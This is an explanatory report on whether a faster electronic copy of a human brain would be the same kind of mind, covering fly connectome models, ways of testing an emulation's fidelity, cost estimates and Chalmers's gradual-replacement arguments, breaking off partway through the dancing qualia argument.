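# Would a faster artificial copy of a brain be the same kind of mind?

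## What could "the same thing" mean here?

A brain emulation is a working model of a particular brain, built from measurements of its structure and meant to reproduce its activity. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic method as scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on suitable hardware. The model should then behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Philosophers still discuss it because an emulation might have some traits without others that always accompany them in people. For example, it might talk like a conscious being without being one.

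Suppose engineers make an electronic copy of an adult human brain in which every neuron has a counterpart with the same connections and the same responses to incoming signals. Cameras, microphones and a real or virtual body let the copy perceive and act. The engineers then run it a thousand times faster than the original, a speed-up factor of s = 1,000, where s = 1 is the brain's own speed. In one hour by the clock, the copy goes through neural events that would take the brain 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks. Assume for now that the speed-up is uniform, meaning that every process inside the copy runs faster by the same factor, so the relative timing of events inside it stays the same.

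Whether a fast electronic copy of a brain is the same thing as a brain depends on the respect in which we compare them.

### Neurons, and why electronics can outrun them

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, collect input from other cells. When that input pushes the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a thin fibre called the axon. The axon's branches meet other cells at junctions called synapses, where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A neuron can have thousands or tens of thousands of these connections, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Learning changes their strengths, so a copy with the wrong synapses would not be a copy of any particular person, even if its cells were right.

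The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces this figure to a study of four male brains, which supports only the claim that the average is between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count Goriely could find, from five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and he found no good explanation for the gap. *Brain Entropy During Aging Through a Free Energy Principle Approach* estimates that the brain has around 100 trillion synapses and about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. Most of these other cells are glia, which support neurons and may do some signalling of their own. A literal "neuron for neuron" copy would therefore leave out about half the brain's cells.

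All of this is slow by the standards of electronics. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. Many neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, fire a few times a second or less on average, and few can sustain more than several hundred spikes a second. Spikes also travel slowly. *Dynamic Communications Between GABAA Switch, Local Connectivity, and Synapses During Cortical Development* gives 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second as the range usually reported over short distances in the cortex. At 0.5 metres per second, a spike takes two milliseconds to travel a millimetre. Spikes travel faster along axons that are thicker or have a fatty sheath of myelin. Axon thickness varies by a factor of more than 100 across the mammalian nervous system, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*. *Efficient communication dynamics on macro-connectome, and the propagation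 speed* gives an estimate of 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second for signals between whole brain regions, which is about walking pace.

Neurons are slow because of their materials. A neuron lets charged atoms through pores in its membrane, and at most synapses a chemical drifts across a gap. A transistor shifts electrons over a tiny distance and can switch in well under a billionth of a second. A pulse in a wire moves at a large fraction of the speed of light. At s = 1,000, the copy must do in a microsecond what a neuron does in a millisecond, and one ordinary processor core can run a few thousand steps in that time.

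That shows only that the parts are quick enough. Getting a machine with tens of billions of simulated neurons to run at s = 1,000 is much harder. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that simulating a mammal's brain even at natural speed strains current hardware, mostly because of memory and the traffic between chips. The thousandfold speed-up is an assumption of the example, though nothing in the physics of the components rules it out.

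### The same individual, or the same kind of thing

"Same" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Numerical identity is the relation a thing has only to itself. Qualitative identity means sharing properties, and it comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* uses dogs as an example. A poodle and a Great Dane are alike in being dogs, and two poodles are more alike but are still two dogs.

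This report asks whether the copy would have the same kind of mind as the original. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and, Chalmers supposes, the same conscious states, yet if somebody kills the twin, Chalmers survives. A copy could likewise have exactly the same kind of mind as its original without being the same person, much as any two people both have human minds. Whether a person could survive by being copied is a serious question for anyone thinking of trying it (Chalmers says he would hesitate), but we can ask what kind of mind the copy has without answering that question.

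### The same in what respect?

Whether two things are the same kind of thing still depends on which features we compare and why, so people can give different answers without being wrong. For a patient and a surgeon, a total artificial heart does what a heart does, because it pumps blood. But it has no heart muscle for a pathologist to study, and an endocrinologist might point out that a natural heart also releases a hormone that helps regulate blood pressure, which a simple pump does not.

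*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical paper on brain-like computer chips, classes total artificial hearts as duplicates of hearts, even though they do not belong to the natural kind "heart". Its reason is that a duplicate needs only the causal powers relevant to the phenomenon in question. That seems right for hearts, since everyone agrees that their main job is pumping. The test is much harder to apply to brains because people disagree about which of a brain's causal powers give it a mind, and that disagreement is a large part of the argument over artificial copies.

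### Four levels of match

The loosest standard requires only that the copy's outward behaviour match the original's in each situation. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a strict version, a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the person well cannot tell whether the answers come from the person or from the copy. Passing this test would not show how the machine produced the answers. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might write convincingly in the diarist's style and express the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, the model would most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the diarist's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

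Behaviourists once held that talk about minds could only be about behaviour. According to "logical" behaviourism, having a toothache is just being disposed to groan, rub one's jaw and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) covers the standard objections that people in agony can suppress every sign of it and that a skilled actor can produce all the signs without the pain. Mental states must therefore depend at least partly on what goes on inside.

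A faster copy could count as the same kind of mind if we compare only broad functions such as memory, attention and planning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) uses the example of a mousetrap, which is anything that traps or kills mice, whatever its design. Similarly, if the essential job of memory is to store information for later use, then anything that does that job in a suitable system is a memory. This comparison is coarse, because two systems could both have a memory and a way of directing attention while their inner workings had almost nothing else in common.

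The mousetrap idea is a simple form of functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on functional organisation and not on substrate. Functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, whatever those parts are made of. The substrate is the physical material and processes that realise the mind, such as living cells or electronic circuits. On a simplified functionalist account, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce the belief that something is wrong, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some pattern of nerve activity plays that role. On this account, a silicon machine with a state that played the same role would also be in pain. Because the role includes effects on other inner states, the actor and the stoic are much less of a problem for functionalism than for behaviourism.

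A far more demanding comparison looks at fine-grained functional organisation, neuron by neuron. Most of the later discussion here relies on the definition in Chalmers (1995), *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. A functional organisation consists of components, the possible states of each, and rules that determine the system's outputs and how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs. Two systems share an organisation if their components and states can be paired so that the same rules hold in both. They are functional isomorphs if they share it at a fine enough grain and are also in corresponding states at the time. The second condition is needed because Chalmers's sleeping twin has the same wiring as Chalmers awake, but certainly not the same experiences.

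A copy could match a brain at many levels of detail. If it matched only the division into left and right hemispheres, almost nothing of interest would follow. Chalmers requires enough detail to determine everything the system is able and disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient. If glia play a part, he adds, they belong to the organisation and need counterparts too. So "neuron for neuron" is best read as shorthand for "every part that makes a functional difference".

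Which parts those are is an open empirical question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract information processing to quantum interactions between molecules. When they polled experts at a 2007 workshop, most guesses ranged from networks of spiking neurons to models that also track the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each part of a cell. Two participants thought early emulations might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes. All these guesses depend on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some scale above the atoms, the larger dynamics stop depending on the finer details. Turbulent water has no such scale, and if brains have none either, emulation is infeasible. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed which biological details are necessary among the field's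 central unsolved problems. The running example assumes that the necessary details can be emulated.

Functional organisation is defined by which state follows which, regardless of how long each step takes. Speeding up the whole system uniformly therefore leaves its internal pattern unchanged, though the world that supplies its inputs does not speed up with it. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise allow a successful emulation to run at a different speed from its original.

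Last come the physical processes themselves: charged atoms crossing membranes, chemicals diffusing across synapses, cells burning sugar and repairing themselves. A second brain grown from living tissue could match on these. An electronic copy does not, however good it is. (Something that shares the relevant physical processes is a duplicate; something that shares only the mathematical structure is a simulation.)

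An exact physical match, in corresponding states, would also mean the same fine-grained organisation, broad functions and behaviour. A match in fine-grained organisation brings the same broad functions and, allowing for speed, the same behaviour. The reverse does not follow, as the diary model shows. The copy in the running example therefore resembles its original in behaviour, broad functions and fine-grained organisation, but differs in physical processes and pace. People disagree about how much those two differences matter.

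### Three questions that come apart

Whether the copy is the same kind of mind is partly a question about abilities, such as whether it remembers, reasons and makes plans. The harder question is whether it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like for the copy to see red or have a headache, rather than just sort colours or report damage. Chalmers divides theorists into those who hold that consciousness is essentially biological and those who hold that the right causal structure is enough. The two groups could agree on every measurable fact about the copy and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

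"The same thing" could mean that the copy matters morally in the same way as the original. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Someone who smashes a laptop may wrong its owner, but not the laptop. If the copy has moral status, switching it off or making it work without rest could wrong the copy itself, whoever owns the hardware.

"The same thing" could also mean that the copy competes for work on the same terms. An employer who wants accounts done may care only about the quality of the work, its price and how soon it arrives. To that employer, a thousandfold speedup could matter a great deal, even if it didn't change what kind of mind the copy has.

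Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished some of these in their list of success criteria, which has separate entries for filling a social role, such as a job, for having the same kind of subjective states as the original, and for being the same person. They said it was not obvious how the three relate, and set them all aside as too poorly understood. The list does not include moral status. A copy could easily do well on one question and badly on another. For example, a machine that felt nothing might still take over an accountant's job, and a copy that felt everything its original feels might be too expensive for any employer to run.

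## How much of a brain do present artificial copies reproduce?

In the running example, every neuron of a human brain has an electronic counterpart that responds as the original would. Nobody has built such a copy for any animal, not even the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The fruit fly is the most useful case because researchers have mapped nearly all of its wiring and several groups have built running models from the map.

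### From a dead brain to a running program

An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. FlyWire, the first complete connectome of a fly's brain, took 33 person-years of labour, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). The finished map is in effect a table of how many synapses run from each neuron to every other.

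Electron microscope images show very little of the brain's chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the images reveal almost nothing about which receptors are at a synapse or which ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through) are in a membrane. Both help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Tracing neurons through the images also introduces errors, and proofreading of a fruit fly larva's connectome suggested that some connections had been missed. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that if synapses store memories, missed synapses in a human copy could amount to amnesia.

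Next, the modeller needs a rule for how each neuron behaves. The simplest in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which reduces the cell to a single voltage that has a firing threshold and leaks back towards its resting value between inputs. More detailed models follow the ion channels, or divide the cell's branches into many compartments, sometimes thousands. According to Linssen and Koene, compartment models predict the firing of real neurons very well, but each added detail requires supporting measurements and more computing power.

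Each connection then needs a sign and a strength. The sign depends on whether the chemical that the synapse releases excites or inhibits the next cell, and software can often predict the chemical from the images. Modellers commonly use the number of synapses between the two cells as the strength, but this is a rough estimate because individual synapses differ in strength and delay. If the strengths are fixed, the model cannot learn. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond, for example when an animal is hungry.

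Recordings from living neurons could supply many of the missing numbers, but too few recordings exist. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Schons, one of the co-authors, writes in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that the best recordings from *C. elegans* cover about half its neurons while the worm is held still, and less than a third while it crawls. Recordings and a connectome from the same animal are rarer still, so modellers combine one animal's wiring with measurements from others. The result is closer to a model of a typical fly than to a copy of a particular one.

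The last step is to give the model a body, real or virtual, and surroundings to act in. The connectome alone does not determine which sensory neurons a given sight or touch should excite, or how the firing of motor neurons should move a leg, so the model's builders have to decide both.

### A fly brain that responds to sugar

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took about the simplest option at every step. They modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain, joined by some 50 million synaptic connections, and gave every neuron the same integrate-and-fire rule. For neuron *i*, with voltage $v_i$ and incoming drive $g_i$, the rule is

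$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{rest})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

In the first equation, the voltage follows the drive with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. In the second, the drive decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When a neuron *j* that connects to *i* fires, $g_i$ abruptly rises if *j* is excitatory, or falls if it is inhibitory, after a short delay. The change is 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. Solving the equations shows that about 160 excitatory synapses must act together to make a resting neuron fire.

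The figure of 0.275 millivolts was the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues set it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis (feeding tube), fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the connectome, from software predictions of each neuron's signalling chemical, or from earlier measurements on flies.

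They then made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at between 10 and 200 spikes a second and recorded which other neurons became active. At the lowest rate 45 neurons responded, and at the highest 455 did, including motor neurons that real flies use in feeding. To test whether the wiring was responsible, the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run with the true wiring, but in only 1 run out of 100 with the shuffled wiring. This is good evidence that this part of the fly's behaviour depends on which neurons are connected to which, and that the map has captured those connections.

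The model also predicted things that nobody yet knew. Taste neurons called Ir94e neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they attract the fly to it. In the model they suppressed feeding, though they could not stop the response to a strong sugar signal. The researchers engineered flies whose Ir94e neurons fired under red light, and the flies behaved as predicted with both weak and strong sugar. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae both connect directly to the same grooming neuron. In the model only one group excited it strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this.

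The model's failures mostly come from known omissions. Its neurons are all silent until stimulated, whereas real brains are always active. Some neurons work by inhibiting others that are already active, which has no effect in the model when nothing is active yet. This is probably why it wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not trigger feeding. The model also missed the role of another type, Usnea. It leaves out neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules, and disabling a gene that Usnea needs to process them impaired feeding just as silencing the cells did.

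Press reports and promotional material give two different figures for the model's accuracy. The paper's overall figure is 91 per cent, the share of 164 predictions that agreed with experiments. A launch announcement that Human Progress reposted claims that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That number may come from the paper's largest single experiment, in which the researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. So 101 of the 106 predictions, or 95 per cent, were correct.

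So the 91 per cent figure stands, but even that makes the model look slightly better than it is. Only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been 87 per cent accurate. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues put its accuracy on the predictions outside this experiment at 84 per cent.

These predictions are also mostly yes-or-no, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it reduces feeding. Shiu and colleagues say that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right. The model has a counterpart for nearly every neuron in the central brain, but the counterparts don't generally respond as the originals do, which a match in fine-grained organisation would require. It reproduces a few routes from sensation to movement surprisingly well, given how little went into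 it.

Training a model built from the wiring can improve its match to the brain. Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* describes a separate model of the fly's visual system that predicts the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduces the results of more than two dozen earlier experiments. Its builders started from the connectome and adjusted the unknown parameters until the network could do a visual task. Training can fill gaps in the map, but it can also produce a network that does the task differently from the fly, so comparing the model with recordings matters even more.

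### A body for the model

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that finds its way to food by taste, stops to groom when simulated dust collects on it, and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims.

The fly combines Shiu's brain model with the visual model and with NeuroMechFly, a published virtual body that has 87 joints and moves according to simulated physics. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, computes the brain's response and moves the body. For example, virtual dust excites touch neurons in the antennae, and sugar on a leg excites taste neurons. Eon concedes that updating every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

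The brain model controls the body through a handful of its output neurons. Two steer, another sets walking speed, another starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the movements of real flies, turn these commands into joint movements. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons running from its brain to its body, and they work in groups. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each control neuron should affect the body, and they call these choices somewhat arbitrary.

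The visual neurons are active, but Eon calls their activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does. Learning, hunger, hormones and changes in the synapses are largely absent. The simulated fly cannot become full, so eating does not change its response to sugar as it would in a living fly.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such demonstrations can be about the role of the fly's wiring. The researchers built a deliberately absurd creature by connecting the 302-neuron connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs, to a virtual fly's body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons. They then trained a separate artificial network to turn the worm's motor activity into leg movements, using deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to raise a score.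 The creature walked very much like a fly.

All the learning happened in the added network, so the worm's connectome supplied little more than a rich source of changing signals. Brunton and colleagues argue that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well. Passing a test of outward behaviour was therefore no evidence that the simulated brain was accurate.

It is less clear how far this criticism applies to Eon. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon, too, used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, while Eon's account describes hand-chosen links to controllers that could already produce walking. If Eon's account is right, the links have some biological basis, since each control neuron has a known role in the behaviour it drives. But the realistic leg movements, which make the video so striking, would still come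 from the controllers. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that a random network connected to the same body might also produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell. Shiu agreed that Eon's system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

The obvious check is to shuffle the connectome and see whether the virtual fly still grooms and feeds at the right moments. Shiu and colleagues did this for MN9's response to sugar in the brain model alone, but Eon's account includes no such test for the fly with a body. Until someone runs one, the best evidence about the brain model remains the 2024 experiments, which did not need a virtual body.

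### Flies that play video games

The MaleCNS connectome, a larger map that appeared in 2026, covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). Unlike FlyWire, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Mineault calls this a potential game changer because a modeller can now follow signals most of the way from the brain to the muscles.

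Within days of Google's announcement in September, programmers had connected the map to video games. In the best-documented case, Alex Wormuth used it to play the shooting game Doom. His program converts each frame of the game into signals for 3,335 of the fly's brightness-sensing neurons and 811 colour-sensing ones, then converts the resulting activity into turns, steps and shots. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, this changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in a part of the brain that real flies use to form associations.

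Wormuth's project therefore has a form of plasticity, which Eon's fly mostly lacks. This has not yet helped the character, which Infobae found still failed to survive after thousands of rounds. According to PlayGround.ru, Wormuth warns that there is no evidence of learning, and an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning. Another programmer, Jessica Paquette, connected the model to Super Mario 64 "just for fun". Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a clip in which Mario keeps taking off and bumping into a wall.

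Other demonstrations looked more successful, including one of a fly playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on one track, barely used what it saw, and could not play other tracks. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in projects that put a flexible trainable program on top of it or adjusted its connections until it did the task.

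We can't learn much about flies from the failures either. A living fly would presumably be bad at Doom too, so playing badly doesn't show that the model is a bad copy. A better test would give the model a task that flies do, such as learning to avoid a smell that comes with a shock, and compare its mistakes with theirs.

Flies are also a favourable case for this kind of copying. Mineault notes that their brains have similar wiring from one fly to the next, and that this wiring drives much of what they do. Learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex, so a map that ignores the strengths of individual synapses might lose much more of a person than of a fly.

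### Matching a single neuron

Some engineers have worked on reproducing one neuron at a time. In *A Silicon Neuron* (1991), Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas described an analogue chip whose circuits imitated the currents that flow through a neuron's ion channels. The chip did this with real electrical currents, where a conventional program would calculate them, and it fired in patterns like those of a living neuron. It reproduced the general behaviour of a kind of neuron and was not fitted to any particular cell.

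Later devices have copied neurons much more closely. In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues recorded how living neurons responded to injected currents, estimated the properties of their ion channels from the recordings, and set the components of analogue circuits to match. They used cells from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and cells that help control breathing. Across a wide range of injected currents, the circuits responded almost identically to the living cells.

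This makes it plausible that electronics can reproduce a neuron's electrical responses over short periods. But injecting current into a cell bypasses the synapses, so the test cannot show how thousands of inputs would combine across the cell's branches, or how the connections would change over weeks of learning. Copying a cell this way also requires good recordings from that cell, which nobody could collect for all 86 billion neurons in a human brain with present methods.

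### How would anyone know that a copy was good enough?

Linssen and Koene assume that human emulation will one day work, and ask how to judge the result. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the person's. They propose testing it in both the network's activity and the emulation's behaviour, because they doubt that anyone can simply infer one from the other.

For the network, testers could compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which cells tend to fire together, and how activity spreads after a stimulus. These tests can catch errors that come from the computer rather than the biology. A digital program advances time in small steps, and if the steps are too large, simulated neurons can fire in unison when real ones would not. Smaller steps reduce the problem, but halving them roughly doubles the calculation.

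To compare behaviour, Linssen and Koene suggest using standard psychological tests. In one, people see the word "red" printed in green ink and name the ink's colour. In another, they say whether each item in a sequence matches the one shown a few places earlier. Testers could add tasks from the person's profession and questions about private memories. The emulation should match the original's scores, not beat them, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have trouble reading too. Many such tests measure reaction times, and a copy running at s = 1,000 would fail those unless testers slowed it down or corrected for its speed.

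No emulation will match a brain perfectly, so its builders must decide which mismatches to accept. With a fixed budget, they might model each neuron in more compartments, take smaller time steps, store synapse strengths more precisely, or spend longer correcting the wiring diagram. Linssen and Koene say that nobody knows in advance how much each would help, and that small errors can interact. There is also no agreed way to combine the results into one score. Suppose one copy has perfect recall of the past but cannot form new memories, and another learns normally but has lost a decade of its life. An average score could rate the two as equally faithful, even though they differ in ways that would matter to their families.

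Mapping the brain destroys it, so testers would have to collect the original's scores and recordings beforehand. The copy's results might then drift from the original's for ordinary reasons, because losing a biological body could change anyone's goals and personality. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest testing soon after the copy starts running.

They consider even a large battery of tests necessary but not sufficient. Behavioural tests alone can mislead, as they did with the worm-driven fly. It helps to silence or stimulate groups of neurons in the copy and check whether doing the same in the living brain has the same effect. Shiu and colleagues did this for a few circuits in flies. The field does not yet have a standard test for all emulations, and Zanichelli and colleagues want one that includes controlled interventions. Such tests would be much harder in humans because of ethical limits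 on experimenting inside a living brain.

### How far off are mice and humans?

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade. Each project would probably cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Attempting to emulate a mouse would cost a billion dollars or more, by the summary's estimate. For a human, it suggests an international effort costing at least ten billion dollars, "in about a decade or more".

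How much of a brain can be copied depends largely on the cost of mapping its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary projects a fall to around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would still mean $86 billion for the map alone. To bring a complete human emulation close to $10 billion, mapping costs would have to fall to a few cents per neuron to leave money for everything else.

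Estimates of the time and money needed to map a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, have already fallen sharply. Schons recalls that a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. He now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. He bases this on a technique that swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its connections, proteins that give each neuron its own colour code, and better tracing software. All three exist, but nobody has yet used them to map a whole mouse brain, so the new estimate is best treated as hopeful.

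Computing power is a smaller obstacle, at least for crude models. Schons estimates that about 20 graphics processors could run a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons, and that 20,000 could run a human one, though memory traffic would slow it down. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 such processors. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed, which works out at ten hours by the clock. To reach s = 1,000, the same model would have to run 120,000 times faster. (Special hardware can already run much smaller circuits faster than life.)

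That model had the right number of neurons, but it was not a copy of anyone's brain. Its builders extrapolated the wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The fly model has only about 127,000 neurons, but it is much closer to an emulation because its wiring comes from an actual fly.

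Recording living brains may be the hardest part to scale up. By Schons's figures, current microscopes can measure about a million cells 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Covering a whole human brain would take 17.2 trillion a second. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* predicts that physical limits will rule out complete recordings in mammals, and that researchers will have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and from recordings of a sample of other neurons. Nobody can yet do this reliably, even in small animals. Schons still thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades, but that forecast depends on solving the inference problem and on cheaper maps.

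## Would replacing neurons one by one leave the same mind?

Nobody can yet build a working copy of a human brain, so philosophers have used arguments to try to settle whether one would be conscious. They often imagine turning a person into the copy one cell at a time. These arguments are usually aimed at John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a set of water pipes could have the same organisation as a brain and still not be conscious. Cuda (1985) discussed gradual replacement in *Against Neural Chauvinism*. Neural chauvinism is the view that only neurons can produce consciousness.

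The challenge for Searle is to say when the mind disappears. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in a woman's brain with a device that does the same job. She is presumably still conscious. The surgeon then replaces the rest, one at a time, until no neurons remain. If the final system has no mind, the woman lost hers at some point during the replacements, yet no single replacement seems enough to remove it.

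The argument is shaky in this simple form. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. Chalmers avoids this problem by allowing that consciousness might fade gradually, and then argues that this would have consequences that are very hard to believe.

### What Chalmers wants to prove

Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same fine-grained organisation and are in corresponding states. Chalmers argues that if one has conscious experiences, the other has experiences of exactly the same quality. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels, "qualia".

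Chalmers's principle rules out an unconscious isomorph only under the laws of nature in our world. He accepts that we can describe one without contradicting ourselves, just as we can describe a world without gravity. He also leaves open whether experience is more than the physical processes in the brain, so a dualist could accept the principle.

The principle is also conditional. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that it would still be true if only neurons, glia and the like could realise a brain's organisation. In that case silicon isomorphs could not exist, and the principle would not apply to the electronic copies people could build.

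Where isomorphs are possible, however, the principle implies that a very wide range of systems would have experiences. Ned Block, another critic of functionalism, imagined the population of China organised so that each person did the work of part of a brain. Chalmers accepts that such a population would have experiences if it matched a brain's organisation closely enough. He accepts the same of a system in which one clerk did all the work with marks on paper, though the experiences would not be the clerk's. Many people take this as a reason to reject the principle. Chalmers answers that a hundred billion neurons do produce experience, which seems just as strange.

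### Fading qualia

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with brightly coloured uniforms, a shouting crowd and a throbbing headache. A silicon chip replaces one of his neurons. It detects the electrical and chemical signals that reach it and sends the signals the neuron would have sent. When neighbouring neurons are replaced too, their chips exchange digital signals directly, so the brain's own chemistry continues only outside the growing silicon region and at its edges. The series of replacements ends with an all-silicon system he calls Robot.

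The argument then runs as follows:

1. Assume, for the sake of argument, that Robot has no experience at all.
2. A series of systems runs from Chalmers to Robot. Each has slightly more silicon than the last, and all are functional isomorphs of Chalmers.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience therefore either disappears in a single step or fades over many.
4. It does not disappear in a single step.
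5. If it fades, some system in the middle has faint experiences but judges them to be vivid, because its judgements depend on its organisation, which has not changed.
6. No conscious, rational and attentive being whose mind is working normally is so badly wrong about its own experience.
7. So experience does not fade either. The assumption was false, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers admits he cannot disprove that experience would disappear suddenly. But if replacing a single neuron could end experience, a surgeon could turn a person's experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Nothing would explain why experience disappeared at that neuron and not a million neurons earlier, and Chalmers says that no known fundamental law has a jump of this kind.

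In the unpublished paper *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides replies that small changes often have sudden effects. If you cut a rope one fibre at a time, a vase hanging from it will at some point fall and smash. That is true, but each cut puts more strain on the remaining fibres. Replacing a neuron with a perfect chip puts no extra strain on anything, because every other cell carries on as before, so it is hard to see how the effects could build up to a sudden change.

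The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers calls the system halfway through the replacement Joe. Joe perhaps sees a washed-out pink where Chalmers saw bright red, hears a faint rumble when the crowd is roaring, and barely feels his headache. Yet he says everything Chalmers would say, so he raves about the colours and complains about the noise. If having a belief is a matter of functional organisation, he also believes what he says.

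People lose experience gradually when they fall asleep, for instance, but their abilities and judgements change as well. A closer parallel is a blind patient with brain damage who insists that he can see. Chalmers replies that such patients' reasoning is impaired, while Joe reasons as well as Chalmers himself does.

Searle had imagined a different outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As chips replace your neurons, you realise that you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear yourself calmly say that you see a red object. You would still judge your experience correctly but could not tell anyone about it. Chalmers asks where in the brain this horrified thought could be. The remaining neurons behave just as they would if you were happily watching the game, and Searle can hardly say that the chips are having the thought.

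### Dancing qualia

If the fading argument works, Robot has some experience, but it might not be the same as the original's. Robot might see blue wherever Chalmers sees red. A gradual replacement poses no problem for this idea. A halfway system that saw purple would still be right that the colours were vivid and that they differed from one another. Chalmers therefore needs another argument:

1. Assume that a silicon isomorph sees blue where Chalmers sees red.
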